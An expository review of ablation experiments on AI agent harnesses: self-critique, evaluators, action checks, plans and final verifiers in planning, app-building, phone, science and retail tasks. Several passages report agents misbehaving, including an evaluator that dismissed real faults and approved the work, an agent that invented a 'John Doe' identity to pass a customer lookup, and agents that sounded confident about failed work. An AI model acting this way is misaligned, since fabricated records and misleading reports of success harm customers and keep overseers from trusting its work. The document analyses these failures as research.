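The two sets of Blocksworld experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Self-critique had already added 15 points to GPT-4's score in ordinary Blocksworld. Its worst failure was in graph colouring, which Bohnet and colleagues didn't test. The results conflict most clearly in Mystery Blocksworld, where, with self-critique, GPT-4's score fell from 4% to 0% and Gemini's rose from 22.3% to 35.2%.

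The prompts explain a good part of the difference. Bohnet and colleagues reran the earlier critique prompts with Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the puzzles were in ordinary English and the prompt didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, self-critique moved success from 18.5% to 19.2%. Success rose from 39.2% to 65.0% when the puzzles were in a formal planning language and the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Because the model was the same throughout, a better model can't explain all of the difference, but it may explain some, since Gemma didn't improve. The 16 solved puzzles also gave Gemini a stronger start.

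The effect of self-critique also depends on the kind of task. A Blocksworld critic can apply a list of rules, whereas the critic of a maths word problem must judge whether the reasoning makes sense. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) compares tasks that differ in this way, using newer models. Its most easily checked task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. On that task, revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.6% to 92.7%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, Haiku changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

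Stav and colleagues also had other language models rate how easily answers could be checked in each subtask of a reasoning benchmark. Revision tended to help more where answers were easier to check, with a correlation of 0.65. This supports the explanation from explicit rules, though the ratings are model judgements. Critics in agents may have more information than the critics in these studies, for instance if they can see a screen or run the software.

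### Spending the same calls another way

Removing a critic also removes the model calls used for critiques and revisions. In the Gemini ablation, the full loop made about six calls per puzzle, compared with one for the first plan. A fair test would give the agent without a critic the same number of calls, to use for retries or for voting among several answers. Bohnet and colleagues didn't include such a comparison.

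Simple alternatives have done well on other tasks. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran Reflexion and other agents on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. In their baselines, GPT-4 wrote a new program whenever the last one failed the example tests printed in the problem, up to five attempts in total. One version also made the sampling more random with each retry. The table gives averages over five runs, with the cost of the whole benchmark.

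| Agent | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| Plain retries | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Retries with rising randomness | 93.2% | $2.45 |

Reflexion cost twice as much as a single attempt and did slightly worse. The retries used an external verifier, so their success isn't evidence against checking. It suggests that once tests can reject a bad program, a fresh attempt may help more than a written reflection. However, GPT-4 was already close to solving HumanEval, and reflection could still help on harder programming tasks.

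A stricter comparison matches the amount of text that each method generates. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared several reasoning methods with majority voting in this way on two maths benchmarks, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In majority voting, the model answers the question several times and the harness keeps the most common answer. No method reliably beat voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in 10 the method did reliably worse. Voting scored higher in all 18 comparisons where the model rewrote its answer after criticism or chose among its own answers.

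On competition maths, a single answer from the largest model was right 66.7% of the time and used 543 tokens (the fragments of text that a model generates). Three rounds of critique and rewriting used 2,627 tokens and also scored 66.7%. Using the same number of tokens for voting would have raised accuracy to 73.0%. A conventional ablation can miss this difference because the critique rounds look harmless but useless when compared only with the single answer. On the smallest model, the ordinary version of Reflexion approved its first answer to every question and so never retried, which amounts to a hit rate of zero.

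These are small models by current standards. Mirzaei found that at 7 billion parameters, the penalty for letting the model choose among its own answers had nearly disappeared, but the penalty for rewriting remained. Maths also suits voting, because correct solutions to a problem end in the same number.

Blocksworld is much less suited to voting because two correct plans can use different actions, so they may not count as votes for the same answer. That may be why GPT-4 scored only 42% with voting among 15 plans, compared with 55% with self-critique. Retrying without a checker is also a weak alternative. If every new plan had the same 50% chance of being right, the last of three would still be right half the time. Extra attempts help only if something picks out the good plans or makes the later ones better, so Gemini's critic probably helped.

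The extra reasoning is harder to rule out as an explanation. Gemini's planning prompt asked for only the plan, while the critic could write out the state after every action. A fairer comparison would let the planner track the state in the same way before its first answer, with the same token budget. Huang and colleagues found that a better first prompt outperformed self-correction in a writing task with required words. Self-correction using seven calls had raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%, but a single call scored 81.8% when the first prompt included the full requirements. Self-correction then lowered that score to 75.1%.

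## Critics and action checks on long tasks

In the planning puzzles, the model judged its plan using the same text it had written the plan from. On longer tasks, an agent's actions change something outside the model, such as a program, a phone screen or a simulated laboratory, so a check can examine the result. Its timing also matters, because some mistakes are easy to repair and others end the task at once.

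### An evaluator that uses the program

*Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026), by Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic, describes a harness that builds whole web applications from a prompt of one to four sentences. The harness divides the work among three Claude agents.

The planner expands the prompt into a full product description. It is instructed to be ambitious about features but to leave out technical detail, because a wrong detail at this stage would carry through into the code. The generator then writes the application one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agree on a list of requirements for the finished feature. The list for a game's level editor had 27 items.

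After the sprint, the evaluator uses Playwright, a browser-control tool, to open the application and click through it as a user would. It also tests the server and the database, then grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the generator gets a list of faults to repair. One fault was in a tool for filling a rectangle with tiles, which placed them only where the mouse drag began and ended. The code for filling the rectangle existed, but releasing the mouse didn't trigger it properly.

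The evaluator is still a language model, and giving it a separate role didn't make it strict. In early runs it found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt over several rounds. Tuning the evaluator this way was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

Rajasekaran compared the harness with a single agent by giving both the same one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5.

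| Setup | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 20 minutes | $9 | Characters appeared but didn't respond to the controls |
| Full harness | 6 hours | $200 | A playable game with flaws in its physics and levels |

This is engineering evidence from very few runs. Rajasekaran built the harness, tuned the evaluator to match a personal standard, and then judged the results, with no hidden scorer. The two setups also differed in much more than the evaluator, since the planner turned the request into 16 features spread over ten sprints. The single agent could have made about 22 attempts for $200. The logs show that the evaluator can find real faults, but we can't tell from this comparison how much it raises the success rate.

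An earlier experiment with web page design suggests that some of the benefit comes from the grading criteria. Rajasekaran gave the criteria to both the generator and the evaluator, and the first pages, made before any feedback, were noticeably better than pages made without the criteria. An ablation that removed the evaluator and its criteria together would therefore overstate the benefit of the feedback. Rajasekaran also regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one, so more rounds of criticism didn't always help.

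### What a stronger model made unnecessary

The full harness was slow and expensive, so Rajasekaran tried to simplify it. The first attempt cut many parts at once, but the results got worse and it was hard to tell which missing part was responsible. Rajasekaran then removed one part at a time, a leave-one-out ablation, but judged the results by inspection rather than with a score.

Some parts had compensated for weaknesses that newer models no longer had:

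- **Context resets.** An earlier harness periodically cleared the context and passed written notes to a fresh agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had needed this because it tended to wrap up too early when it seemed to be running out of context. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets and let the software summarise older material automatically.
- **Sprints.** Opus 4.6 could build for more than two hours without losing track, so Rajasekaran removed the division into sprints. The evaluator now tested the application after a complete build.

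The planner stayed because without it the generator started coding immediately and produced an application with fewer features. The evaluator stayed too, since it was still useful on harder parts of a build, although it was a waste of money where Opus 4.6 was already reliable.

A run with the simplified harness, which built a music production program, gives a breakdown of the costs.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
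|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| Three rounds of checking | 25 minutes | $10.39 |
| Two rounds of repairs | 1 hour 13 minutes | $42.77 |

The first check found that users couldn't drag audio clips along the timeline. The second found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. Without the evaluator, the harness would have wrongly accepted this program as finished. But the evaluator cost about $53 rather than $10 once the repairs prompted by its reports are included. It also couldn't judge how the music sounded, since Claude can't hear it.

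The two runs can't show how the evaluator's value depends on the model, because the application and the harness changed along with the model. Jain (2026), in *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, tested this more directly on a smaller job. Agents built a web service for finding products, and an attempt succeeded only if the service passed all 178 tests in a separate suite. In one condition, the agents also had detailed specifications, examples and tools that tested the service as they worked. Each model made ten attempts in each condition.

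GPT-6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model, succeeded every time in both conditions, but the harness raised its average cost from $0.41 to $2.68. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts without the harness and 10 of 10 with it, at $0.27 each. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The harness might also have helped GPT-6 Sol on a task that model sometimes failed. The harness combined better instructions with test feedback, so the gain isn't due to checking alone. Jain founded a company that makes testing tools, though the GPT-6 Sol result doesn't favor them.

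### Reviewing every tap on a phone

An evaluator that waits for a complete build can let an early mistake affect hours of work. *Mobile-Agent-RAG* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reviews each action immediately afterward. The agent operates several apps on a real Android phone. A typical task is to find a well-reviewed ramen restaurant in Maps and write a summary in Notes.

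One part of the harness plans the task, and another chooses each tap, swipe or text entry. Both can look up examples that people have checked. The Action Reflector compares the screen before and after each action and classifies the result as a success, a wrong page or no change. It also updates the records of progress and errors. The Notetaker stores information the agent will need later, such as a restaurant's rating.

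The benchmark has 50 tasks. Zhou and colleagues used half to build the library of examples and tested the agent on the other 25, so each test task is worth 4 points. These are the results with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the model:

| Version | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76% | 19 of 25 |
| Without the Action Reflector | 24% | 6 of 25 |
| Without the Notetaker | 20% | 5 of 25 |

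Zhou and colleagues report no repeat runs for these two ablations, but the losses are too large to explain by chance. Even if the full system and the version without the Reflector had succeeded on entirely different tasks, a split of 19 to 6 would occur by chance only about once in 70 times. The two ablated versions differ by only one task, so the results don't show which part matters more.

The agent's accuracy on individual actions helps explain the Reflector's large effect. In the full system, 90.1% of actions were correct and a task took about 19 steps. If mistakes were independent and any one of them made the task fail, only about 14% of tasks would succeed. The full system succeeded on 76%, so it must have recovered from many mistakes. Removing the Reflector did not significantly change the accuracy of individual actions, which is consistent with the Reflector helping the agent recover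 from mistakes rather than avoid them.

The Reflector's verdicts were right on 94.7% of steps, but a reviewer that approved every action would have been right on about 90%. The extra accuracy could still be valuable if it comes from catching wrong turns. The review accounts for about 31% of the tokens used at each step.

As with Voyager's self-check, this ablation removed more than a judgement of success, because the Reflector also maintains the logs that the other parts use to track progress and decide when to change the plan. A sham control could have kept the logs of actions and screens while withholding the judgement of whether each action worked.

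The scoring rules may also have enlarged the effect. A run counted as a success only if the agent finished within 30 steps, made no false claim of completion, and never repeated an action more than five times in a row. An agent that can't tell when a tap did nothing is likely to break the last rule. Counting the runs that failed under each rule would show whether the Reflector mainly prevented this kind of repetition.

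The Notetaker's results fit a different explanation. Most of the tasks end with a written summary, so an agent without notes could open the right apps, find the right facts and then have nothing accurate to write. Human annotators also scored how many checklist items the agent completed for each task. The agent still completed about two-thirds of them without the Notetaker, compared with a little over half without the Reflector.

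### Counting the error that a check should stop

Both phone ablations show a large drop in success, but the reasons have to be inferred. To test why each part matters, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Trace-to-Architecture*, decided which error each part should prevent, then counted that error with and without the part.

Their main ablation used ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Agents earn up to 100 points per task. In many tasks, the agent answers with a "focus" action, such as focusing on the animal with the longest life span. Focusing on the wrong object can end the task immediately with a score of −100.

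The model doing the tasks was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A second model, Claude Opus 5, read trajectories from training tasks and improved the harness by adding three parts:

- Skill cards, which are short texts with facts and procedures for particular kinds of task.
- A memory of what the agent has already observed during the task.
- An action check, which is a set of rules in ordinary code. It examines an action before the simulator carries it out. If the action breaks a rule, the harness blocks it and tells the model why.

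Wang and colleagues then froze the harness and ran it on 241 new tasks. The complete version averaged 85.2 points. Removing any one of the three parts lowered the score by 14.3 to 20.2 points.

Before running the ablation, the researchers defined a target error for each part. For the cards, it was a wrong fact or answer, which they identified by reading trajectories without knowing which version produced them. For the action check, it was a focus action that the rules would have blocked. For memory, it was at least three observations whose results the agent already had.

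| Part removed | Tasks with its target error, full system | Tasks with it after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Skill cards | 4 | 28 |
| Action check | 0 | 30 |
| Memory | 14 | 48 |

The zero in the second row is guaranteed, because the check blocks forbidden focus actions. The informative number is 30, which shows that DeepSeek would still try such an action in about one task in eight, even with the cards and memory in place.

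Wang and colleagues found that, without the check, 16 tasks that had ended safely under the full system ended at −100. All 16 contained a focus action that the check would have blocked, and in 12 of them the score reached −100 at that action.

This is stronger causal evidence than a drop in the average score. A lower score shows that removing the check did harm, but not how. The check also blocks invalid and repetitive actions, and its messages might have reminded the model of its goal. In these 12 tasks, each trajectory contains the exact mistake the check was built to stop, followed immediately by the failure it was supposed to prevent.

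The error count is also easier to apply elsewhere than the score, because the 12 fatal actions are the agent's own behavior, while the score also depends on the penalty the benchmark's designers chose. If all 16 tasks would otherwise have earned 100 points, dropping them to −100 would lower the average by 13.3 points. If a fatal mistake scored zero instead, the average would fall by only 6.6 points.

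Each ablated version ran only once, and the researchers compared it with a full-system run from a separate batch. Three runs of the full system had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain losses of 14 points or more. The counts of 30, 16 and 12 would probably change in a rerun, though. A more controlled test would save the simulator's state just before each forbidden action and resume from there several times, with and without the check. This would show how often a blocked agent goes on to finish the task.

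Removing memory lowered the score and more than tripled the number of tasks with repeated observations. But some of the newly fatal tasks contained no such repetition, so preventing repeated observations can't account for all of memory's benefit.

Wang and colleagues also give a formula for separating these effects. Let p be the share of tasks with the target error before a change to the harness, and p′ the share afterwards. Let s_error and s_clean be the average scores, before the change, of tasks with and without the error. Then:

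change in score = (p′ − p) × (s_error − s_clean) + remainder

Suppose that 20% of tasks contain the error and average 10 points, while the rest average 80, for an overall average of 66. If a new check cuts the error to 5% of tasks, the first term is −0.15 × −70, or 10.5 points. If the average actually rises by only 7 points, the remainder is −3.5, and the check may have done some harm elsewhere. This calculation doesn't prove a cause. Hard tasks may both cause the error and score badly for other reasons, in which case the first term overstates the check's benefit.

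Counting how often a rule is triggered also prevents crediting it for successes it didn't cause. In one set of training tasks, the agent had to choose the animal with the shortest life span, and it picked a frog egg over a baby mouse even though a skill card contained that exact example. Claude therefore added a computed ranking of the animals to the prompt, along with a rule that would block a wrong choice. All six life-span tasks then succeeded, but the model chose correctly once it had the ranking and the rule never blocked anything, so these successes don't show whether the rule works.

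### Before or after the action

The three checks differ in who judges, what information they use, and whether a mistake can still be undone.

| | Anthropic's evaluator | Action Reflector | ScienceWorld action check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Claude, as a separate agent | Gemini, in a separate call | Fixed rules written by Claude |
| Evidence | The running application and its database | The screen before and after an action | The proposed action and what the agent has observed so far |
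| When it acts | After a sprint or a full build | After each action | Before the action takes effect |
| Can the agent undo a mistake? | Yes, by changing the code | Often, for example by going back a page | Not if a wrong focus action has ended the task |

A reviewer like the Action Reflector couldn't have saved the 12 tasks in ScienceWorld, because by the time it saw the result, it was too late to recover. A rule applied in advance would have struggled to find the music program's broken record button, since someone had to press the button and see whether it recorded. On a phone, most wrong taps are easy to reverse, so it makes sense to act first and check afterwards. Sending a message or placing an order is harder to reverse, like the focus action in ScienceWorld, so the check needs to come first.

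Blocking actions in advance has its own risk. If the Action Reflector rejects a good tap, the agent may waste a few steps. If a rule forbids a necessary action, the agent may be unable to finish the task. Wang and colleagues encountered the second problem in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. DeepSeek had picked up a cup when the task called for a mug, even though a skill card covered this mistake. Claude turned the card's advice into a rule against picking up the wrong type of object. The rule then stopped the agent from picking up a lamp it needed to examine another object.

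After Claude corrected that rule, the agent completed 98 of 120 training tasks, up from 85 with a minimal harness. But it now failed 17 tasks that it had completed with the minimal harness. Claude read those trajectories and added further checks, such as whether the target was visible and whether the agent was already holding something. In a test on 32 of the training tasks, the revised checks raised the number completed from 21 to 31, and did so again when the researchers repeated the test. Adding a new set of skill cards did not improve the results, so Claude left them out.

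The trajectories also show that the agent responded to the checks. The visibility check rejected 186 actions, and after 168 of those the agent's next action was to move or search. The rule against taking a second object while holding one had less influence. It rejected 59 actions, and the agent put down what it was holding after only 35 of them.

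## Customer-service agents: a placebo plan and a final check

The ablations of Voyager's self-check and the phone agent's Action Reflector would have been easier to interpret with a placebo control. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) used such a control to test written plans for customer-service agents. They also tested a check at the end of each conversation by counting how many wrong and how many correct results it stopped.

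### A retail task and its hidden oracle

The tasks come from the *τ²-Bench* benchmark (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). Its Retail part simulates an online shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders. The agent has tools for looking up and changing the shop's records, and a written policy to follow. A second language model plays the customer, using a script that the agent can't see.

In one script, Ivan Hernandez asks when his order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier. If the shop can't cancel a single item, he will cancel the whole order, but only if the refund goes to a gift card. The agent has to confirm his identity from his name and postcode, because he doesn't remember his email address, and then check whether the order is still pending. The policy doesn't allow partial cancellations, and refunds go back to the original payment method. So unless he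 paid with a gift card, the agent should normally leave the order alone, and it fails if it cancels the order to be helpful.

The oracle compares the shop's database after the conversation with the one correct final state. For some tasks, it also checks that the agent told the customer certain facts, such as a price. It doesn't check the whole policy. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), who introduced the original version of the benchmark in *τ-bench*, point out that an agent can pass without getting the explicit customer confirmation that the policy requires before any change.

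The scoring also contains errors. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 496 runs from four benchmarks, including τ²-bench Retail. The experts disagreed with the official result in 92 of them. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer also made mistakes in 20 of 50 Retail conversations, and in 6 of these the mistake prevented the agent from completing the task. If these errors affect two versions of an agent equally, they will tend to hide a real difference between the versions rather than create a false one.

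### The versions of the agent

Zhang and colleagues started with a minimal agent, which had only the task instructions and tools, and made six other versions by adding parts:

- **Plan.** A person wrote a plan for each task, and the harness put it in the context at the customer's first message.
- **Sham plan.** The harness inserted meaningless text of the same length instead.
- **Evaluator with repair.** The model reviewed its responses during the conversation and could revise them.
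- **Orchestrator.** A set of rules controlled which tools the agent could call and in what order.
- **Final verifier.** The model reviewed the conversation once, after it had ended.
- **Full stack.** This version had the real plan, the evaluator, the orchestrator and the final verifier, plus a memory.

Six models, most of them small or cheap, attempted 16 tasks with these versions in a total of 1,547 runs. A separate experiment tested only plans, using five models and 24 tasks.

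### What the sham plan rules out

There is evidence that extra text alone can change what an agent does. *The Default Trap* (2026), another study of plans in customer-service tasks, found that even neutral guidance changed agents' choices compared with no plan. For the same reason, *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends random text of matching length as a control in experiments that add worked examples to a prompt.

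One of the real plans is 95 words long and has eight steps. The agent should identify the customer, load the account, open the delivered order, find a larger water bottle, find a brighter desk lamp, present both exchanges, adjust them if the customer changes the request, and then carry them out. The sham plan for this task has the same length and wrapper, but consists of shuffled words from the shop's policy. One stretch reads "transfer new needs up receive payment could Each user".

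The researchers paired runs that had the same model, task and attempt number but different plans. Across 265 pairs, from four models and 23 tasks, the real plan raised success by 7.17 percentage points, or 19 more successful runs. The 90% interval is 1.15 to 13.36 points. They estimated it from 5,000 random draws of 23 tasks, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gain for each draw. They drew whole tasks because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. A 95% interval, which is more common, would extend to about zero.

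There is no sign that the sham plan's shuffled words confused the agents, which would have made the real plan look better than it was. Agents with the sham plan did 1.89 points better than agents with no plan, with an interval from −3.45 to 7.09.

The more complex tasks accounted for 16 of the 19 extra successes. When the researchers split the tasks by the number of actions in the correct solution, the real plan added 13.0 points in the more complex group and 2.1 in the simpler one. It makes sense that a list of steps would help more when there are more steps to forget, but this was an exploratory comparison of only 23 tasks.

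The average also depends heavily on two of the models.

| Model | Success with no plan | Gain from real plan over sham | Average gain without this model (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.3% | 13.4 points | 5.1 points (−2.0 to 11.8) |
| Doubao Pro | 52.2% | 4.3 points | 8.2 points (1.6 to 15.2) |
| Kimi | 11.6% | −1.4 points | 10.2 points (4.0 to 16.7) |
| Qwen Turbo | 10.2% | 13.3 points | 5.4 points (−1.5 to 12.6) |

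Leaving out either DeepSeek or Qwen makes the interval include zero. Qwen and Kimi had almost the same success rate with no plan but responded very differently to one, so a low starting score doesn't predict whether a plan will help. The average excludes a fifth model, MiniMax, which failed every paired run with either text.

### What did the plan's author know?

The sham control shows that the content of the plans mattered more than their length, but not that the useful content was planning. A person wrote the plans, and there is no record of what that person knew about the tasks.

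The plan for the water bottle and the lamp may have given the agent part of the answer. It ranks lamps by power source, with AC adapters first, then batteries, then USB, and it allows for the customer revising the request. An agent would normally learn these things from the customer during the conversation, but the plan's author may have taken them from the hidden script. The harness checked the plans for forbidden field names and for long passages copied from the hidden task data, but it would not have caught a paraphrase.

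Plans the agents wrote themselves offer a partial test, because a model writing its own plan has no access to the script. Qwen's own plans beat the sham plan by 17 points. For the other three models, the difference ranged from a 7-point loss to a 3-point gain. So the hand-written plans may have helped DeepSeek because they contained privileged information, or because they were better plans.

In another part of the benchmark, where the agent helps a customer fix a phone, Barres and colleagues put the full sequence of correct actions in the prompt, and agents solved more tasks. That experiment measures how well an agent can carry out a known solution. A test of the value of planning should use a plan written from only the customer's first message and the shop's policy. A readable plan for a different task would be a closer control than shuffled words, just as irrelevant notes can serve as a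 control for useful ones.

### What the final verifier caught

The final verifier runs after the conversation has ended. It is a form of self-critique rather than an external check, since it uses the same model as the agent and has no access to the database. It reads at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and the harness rejects the result if the verifier's reply contains the word "INCOMPLETE".

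The agents with this check completed 229 Retail runs.

| What happened | Correct result | Wrong result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepted it | 76 | 48 | 124 |
| Verifier rejected it | 16 | 83 | 99 |
| Conversation didn't end normally | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 92 | 137 | 229 |

Without the verifier, the harness would have accepted all 131 wrong results from conversations that ended normally, a false pass in 57.2% of runs. The verifier rejected 83 of them, leaving 48 false passes, or 21.0% of runs. The success rate was 40.2% either way, because the oracle scores the database, which the verifier can't change. If the ablation had measured only the success rate, the verifier would have appeared to have no effect.

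The check also makes accepted results more likely to be correct. With it, 76 of 124 accepted results were correct (61%), compared with 92 of 223 (41%) had there been no check. A shop that relied on the verifier would still be wrong about nearly two in five of the requests it considered finished. The verifier also withheld 16 correct results.

These totals hide large differences between models. The following counts, inferred from each model's results, cover wrong results from conversations that ended normally.

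| Model used as agent and verifier | Correct results | Wrong results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 4 of 10 | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen Turbo | 4 of 33 | 25 of 28 |
| GLM-4 Flash | 4 of 48 | 29 of 41 |
| GLM-4 Air | 24 of 48 | 15 of 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26 of 42 | 6 of 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 of 48 | 2 of 16 |

The two DeepSeek models were the best at the tasks but caught only 8 of their 32 wrong results, compared with 75 of 99 for the other four. A better agent's mistakes may be harder to spot from the conversation alone. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that agents in τ²-bench sound confident whether or not their actions succeeded, and that model judges treat this confidence as evidence of success. Qwen's high catch rate doesn't necessarily show good judgement, because it had only four correct results and a verifier that rejected everything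 would have done almost as well.

In a small test on airline tasks, the verifier again rejected 61% of wrong results (25 of 41), but it also rejected 41% of correct ones (7 of 17), compared with 17% in Retail.

A rejection at this stage can't undo what the agent has done. If the agent has refunded the wrong order, the verifier can only alert someone. Trying again may not help, because the shop's policy allows only one exchange per order, so an agent that has exchanged the wrong item can't fix the mistake with a second exchange. The ScienceWorld action check avoided this problem because it ran before the agent acted.

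### When a plan is worth more than a check

The plan mainly raises success and the verifier mainly prevents false passes, so neither is better for every shop. Zhang and colleagues compare them by estimating how much each adds to the value of one attempt:

net value = V × (gain in success) + L × (false passes avoided) − added cost

V is the dollar value of a success, and L is the dollar loss from a false pass. The gain in success and the false passes avoided are shares of attempts, measured against the minimal agent.

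On tasks that change an order or account, with each model weighted equally, the plan raised success by 19.0 points, avoided false passes in 16.8% of attempts, and added $0.004 in cost. The verifier avoided false passes in 48.4% of attempts and added $0.008. It did not raise success, because it acts after the work is done. Suppose a success is worth $5.

| Part added | Net value if a false pass costs $2 | Net value if a false pass costs $200 |
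|---|---|---|
| Plan | $1.28 | $34.44 |
| Final verifier | $0.96 | $96.75 |

The plan is worth more than the verifier when a false pass costs $2, but less when it costs $200. The two are worth the same at about $3. A shop might prefer the plan if its mistakes require only a short apology, but would do better with the verifier if they lead to lost goods and angry customers.

The formula counts only the cost of running the models, which is probably the smallest cost. The verifier rejected 43% of attempts. If an employee spends $2 worth of time on each rejection, that adds $0.86 per attempt, about a hundred times the model cost and most of the $0.96 benefit in the table. The plans have a larger hidden cost, because each one applies to a single customer's request and a shop would need a person or a model to write a new one every time. The 19-point gain is also much larger than the 7.17 points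 in the sham comparison, but it comes from different tasks and models, and the minimal agent had no extra text.

### The full stack did worse than the plan alone

The averages for all seven versions are less reliable than the paired comparisons, because some models and tasks have missing runs.

| Version | Runs | Success | False passes | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 235 | 37.9% | 58.3% | $0.014 |
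| Plan | 237 | 48.1% | 50.2% | $0.014 |
| Sham plan | 235 | 38.3% | 59.6% | $0.014 |
| Evaluator with repair | 235 | 36.2% | 57.0% | $0.027 |
| Orchestrator | 234 | 41.9% | 56.8% | $0.015 |
| Final verifier | 229 | 40.2% | 21.0% | $0.016 |
| Full stack | 142 | 35.9% | 18.3% | $0.074 |

The evaluator doubled the cost without raising the average success rate, but its effect differed between models. Claude Haiku went from 0 successes in 11 runs to 6 in 13, while DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 67% to 54%. In the paired comparison, which gives Claude's few runs as much weight as any other model's, the success rate was 4.3 points higher with the evaluator than with the minimal agent. So there is no clear evidence that the evaluator helps or hurts in general.

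The full stack included the plan but succeeded 12 percentage points less often than the plan alone, at more than five times the cost. It also had far fewer runs, and the missing ones came mostly from the two GLM models. Those models were weaker than DeepSeek, so the missing runs should have raised the full stack's average. If the plan-only runs had the same mix of models as the full stack, their success rate would be about 53%, and the gap would be larger. Differences in which tasks are missing could still explain some of the gap.

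DeepSeek V4 Pro gives the fairest comparison because it had almost no missing runs. It succeeded in 34 of 48 runs with the plan alone and 18 of 47 with the full stack. The full stack used more than three times as many tokens. Eleven of its runs didn't end normally, compared with none for the plan alone. The extra reviews and repairs may have used up the steps the agent needed to finish. The researchers didn't test the full stack with each part removed in turn, so the part responsible is unknown.

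### The cost of checking every action

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of more frequent checks on the original τ-bench, using two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the checked version, the model plans the next step, proposes an action, then judges that action against the shop's or airline's rules. If it rejects the action, it gets up to three attempts per turn, after which the harness accepts the last proposal anyway.

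| Model and tasks | Success without checks | Success with checks | Tokens compared with no checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, Airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, Retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.0 times |

None of the differences in success is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The researchers call the overhead a "verifier tax", though some of it comes from the planning step, which the simpler agent didn't have.

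The checks were supposed to make agents follow the rules, not succeed more often, so Sah and colleagues also counted safe successes, in which the agent completed the task without breaking a rule. In all four rows of the table, less than 5% of runs with the checks were safe successes. In Retail, GPT-OSS-20B usually broke the rules by inventing information. When one customer was reluctant to share personal details, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the system accepted it, and the oracle later scored the run as a success. This agent had no checks, but they might not have helped. The verifier had instructions to approve every identity lookup, since the agent can't identify a customer without one.

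The researchers attribute the poor results mainly to agents failing to recover after a rejection. They report that at most about a quarter of runs with a rejection or a tool error succeeded. But agents succeeded in only 21.3% of runs with neither problem, slightly more than the 18.7% of runs with rejections alone. Success fell to 7.7% in runs with both. Rejected runs may also have involved harder requests, so these differences don't isolate the effect of a rejection.

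*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for controlling agents, rates the certainty of the verifier-tax finding as very low because no independent study has confirmed it. The Retail experiment offers some support on cost, since its evaluator also roughly doubled spending without a clear gain in success. *Sherlock* (2025) found that checking a single output could cost up to 53 times as much as producing it without a check. The final verifier in Retail used less than 1% of the tokens where the researchers have records, because it read a few short messages once instead of reviewing every action.

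## Coding agents: removing file tools and written plans

Every version of the Retail agent had the same tools, because it couldn't look up or change an order without them. A coding agent can lose its special search and editing tools and still work through the shell, so removing them measures only their advantage over shell commands.

### Why coding agents got special tools

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) designed their tools for GPT-4 Turbo, which handled the shell badly. To change a few lines of a file in the shell, the model had to rewrite the whole file or use a substitution command that is awkward for multi-line edits. Neither method displays the result, so an indentation mistake could go unnoticed for many steps.

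The agent's edit tool replaces a range of lines, shows the changed file, and runs a linter, a program that looks for errors in code without running it. If an edit introduces a syntax error, the harness discards it and prompts the model for another. Other tools search the code, returning at most 50 results, or display a file 100 lines at a time. The researchers tested the agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bugs, removing or replacing one tool at a time.

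| Version | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No search tools | 15.7% |
| Edit tool without the linter | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
| No edit tool | 10.3% |
| Separate agent with only a shell | 11.0% |

The edit tool mattered most. Without it, SWE-agent did no better than the shell-only agent, even though it still had its search tools and viewer. The two search rows show that an ablation tests only one design of a tool. Showing matches one at a time was worse than having no search tool, because the model stepped through every match and used up its budget or its context. With no search tools, the agent fixed only seven fewer bugs than the full version, a difference that could be due to chance.

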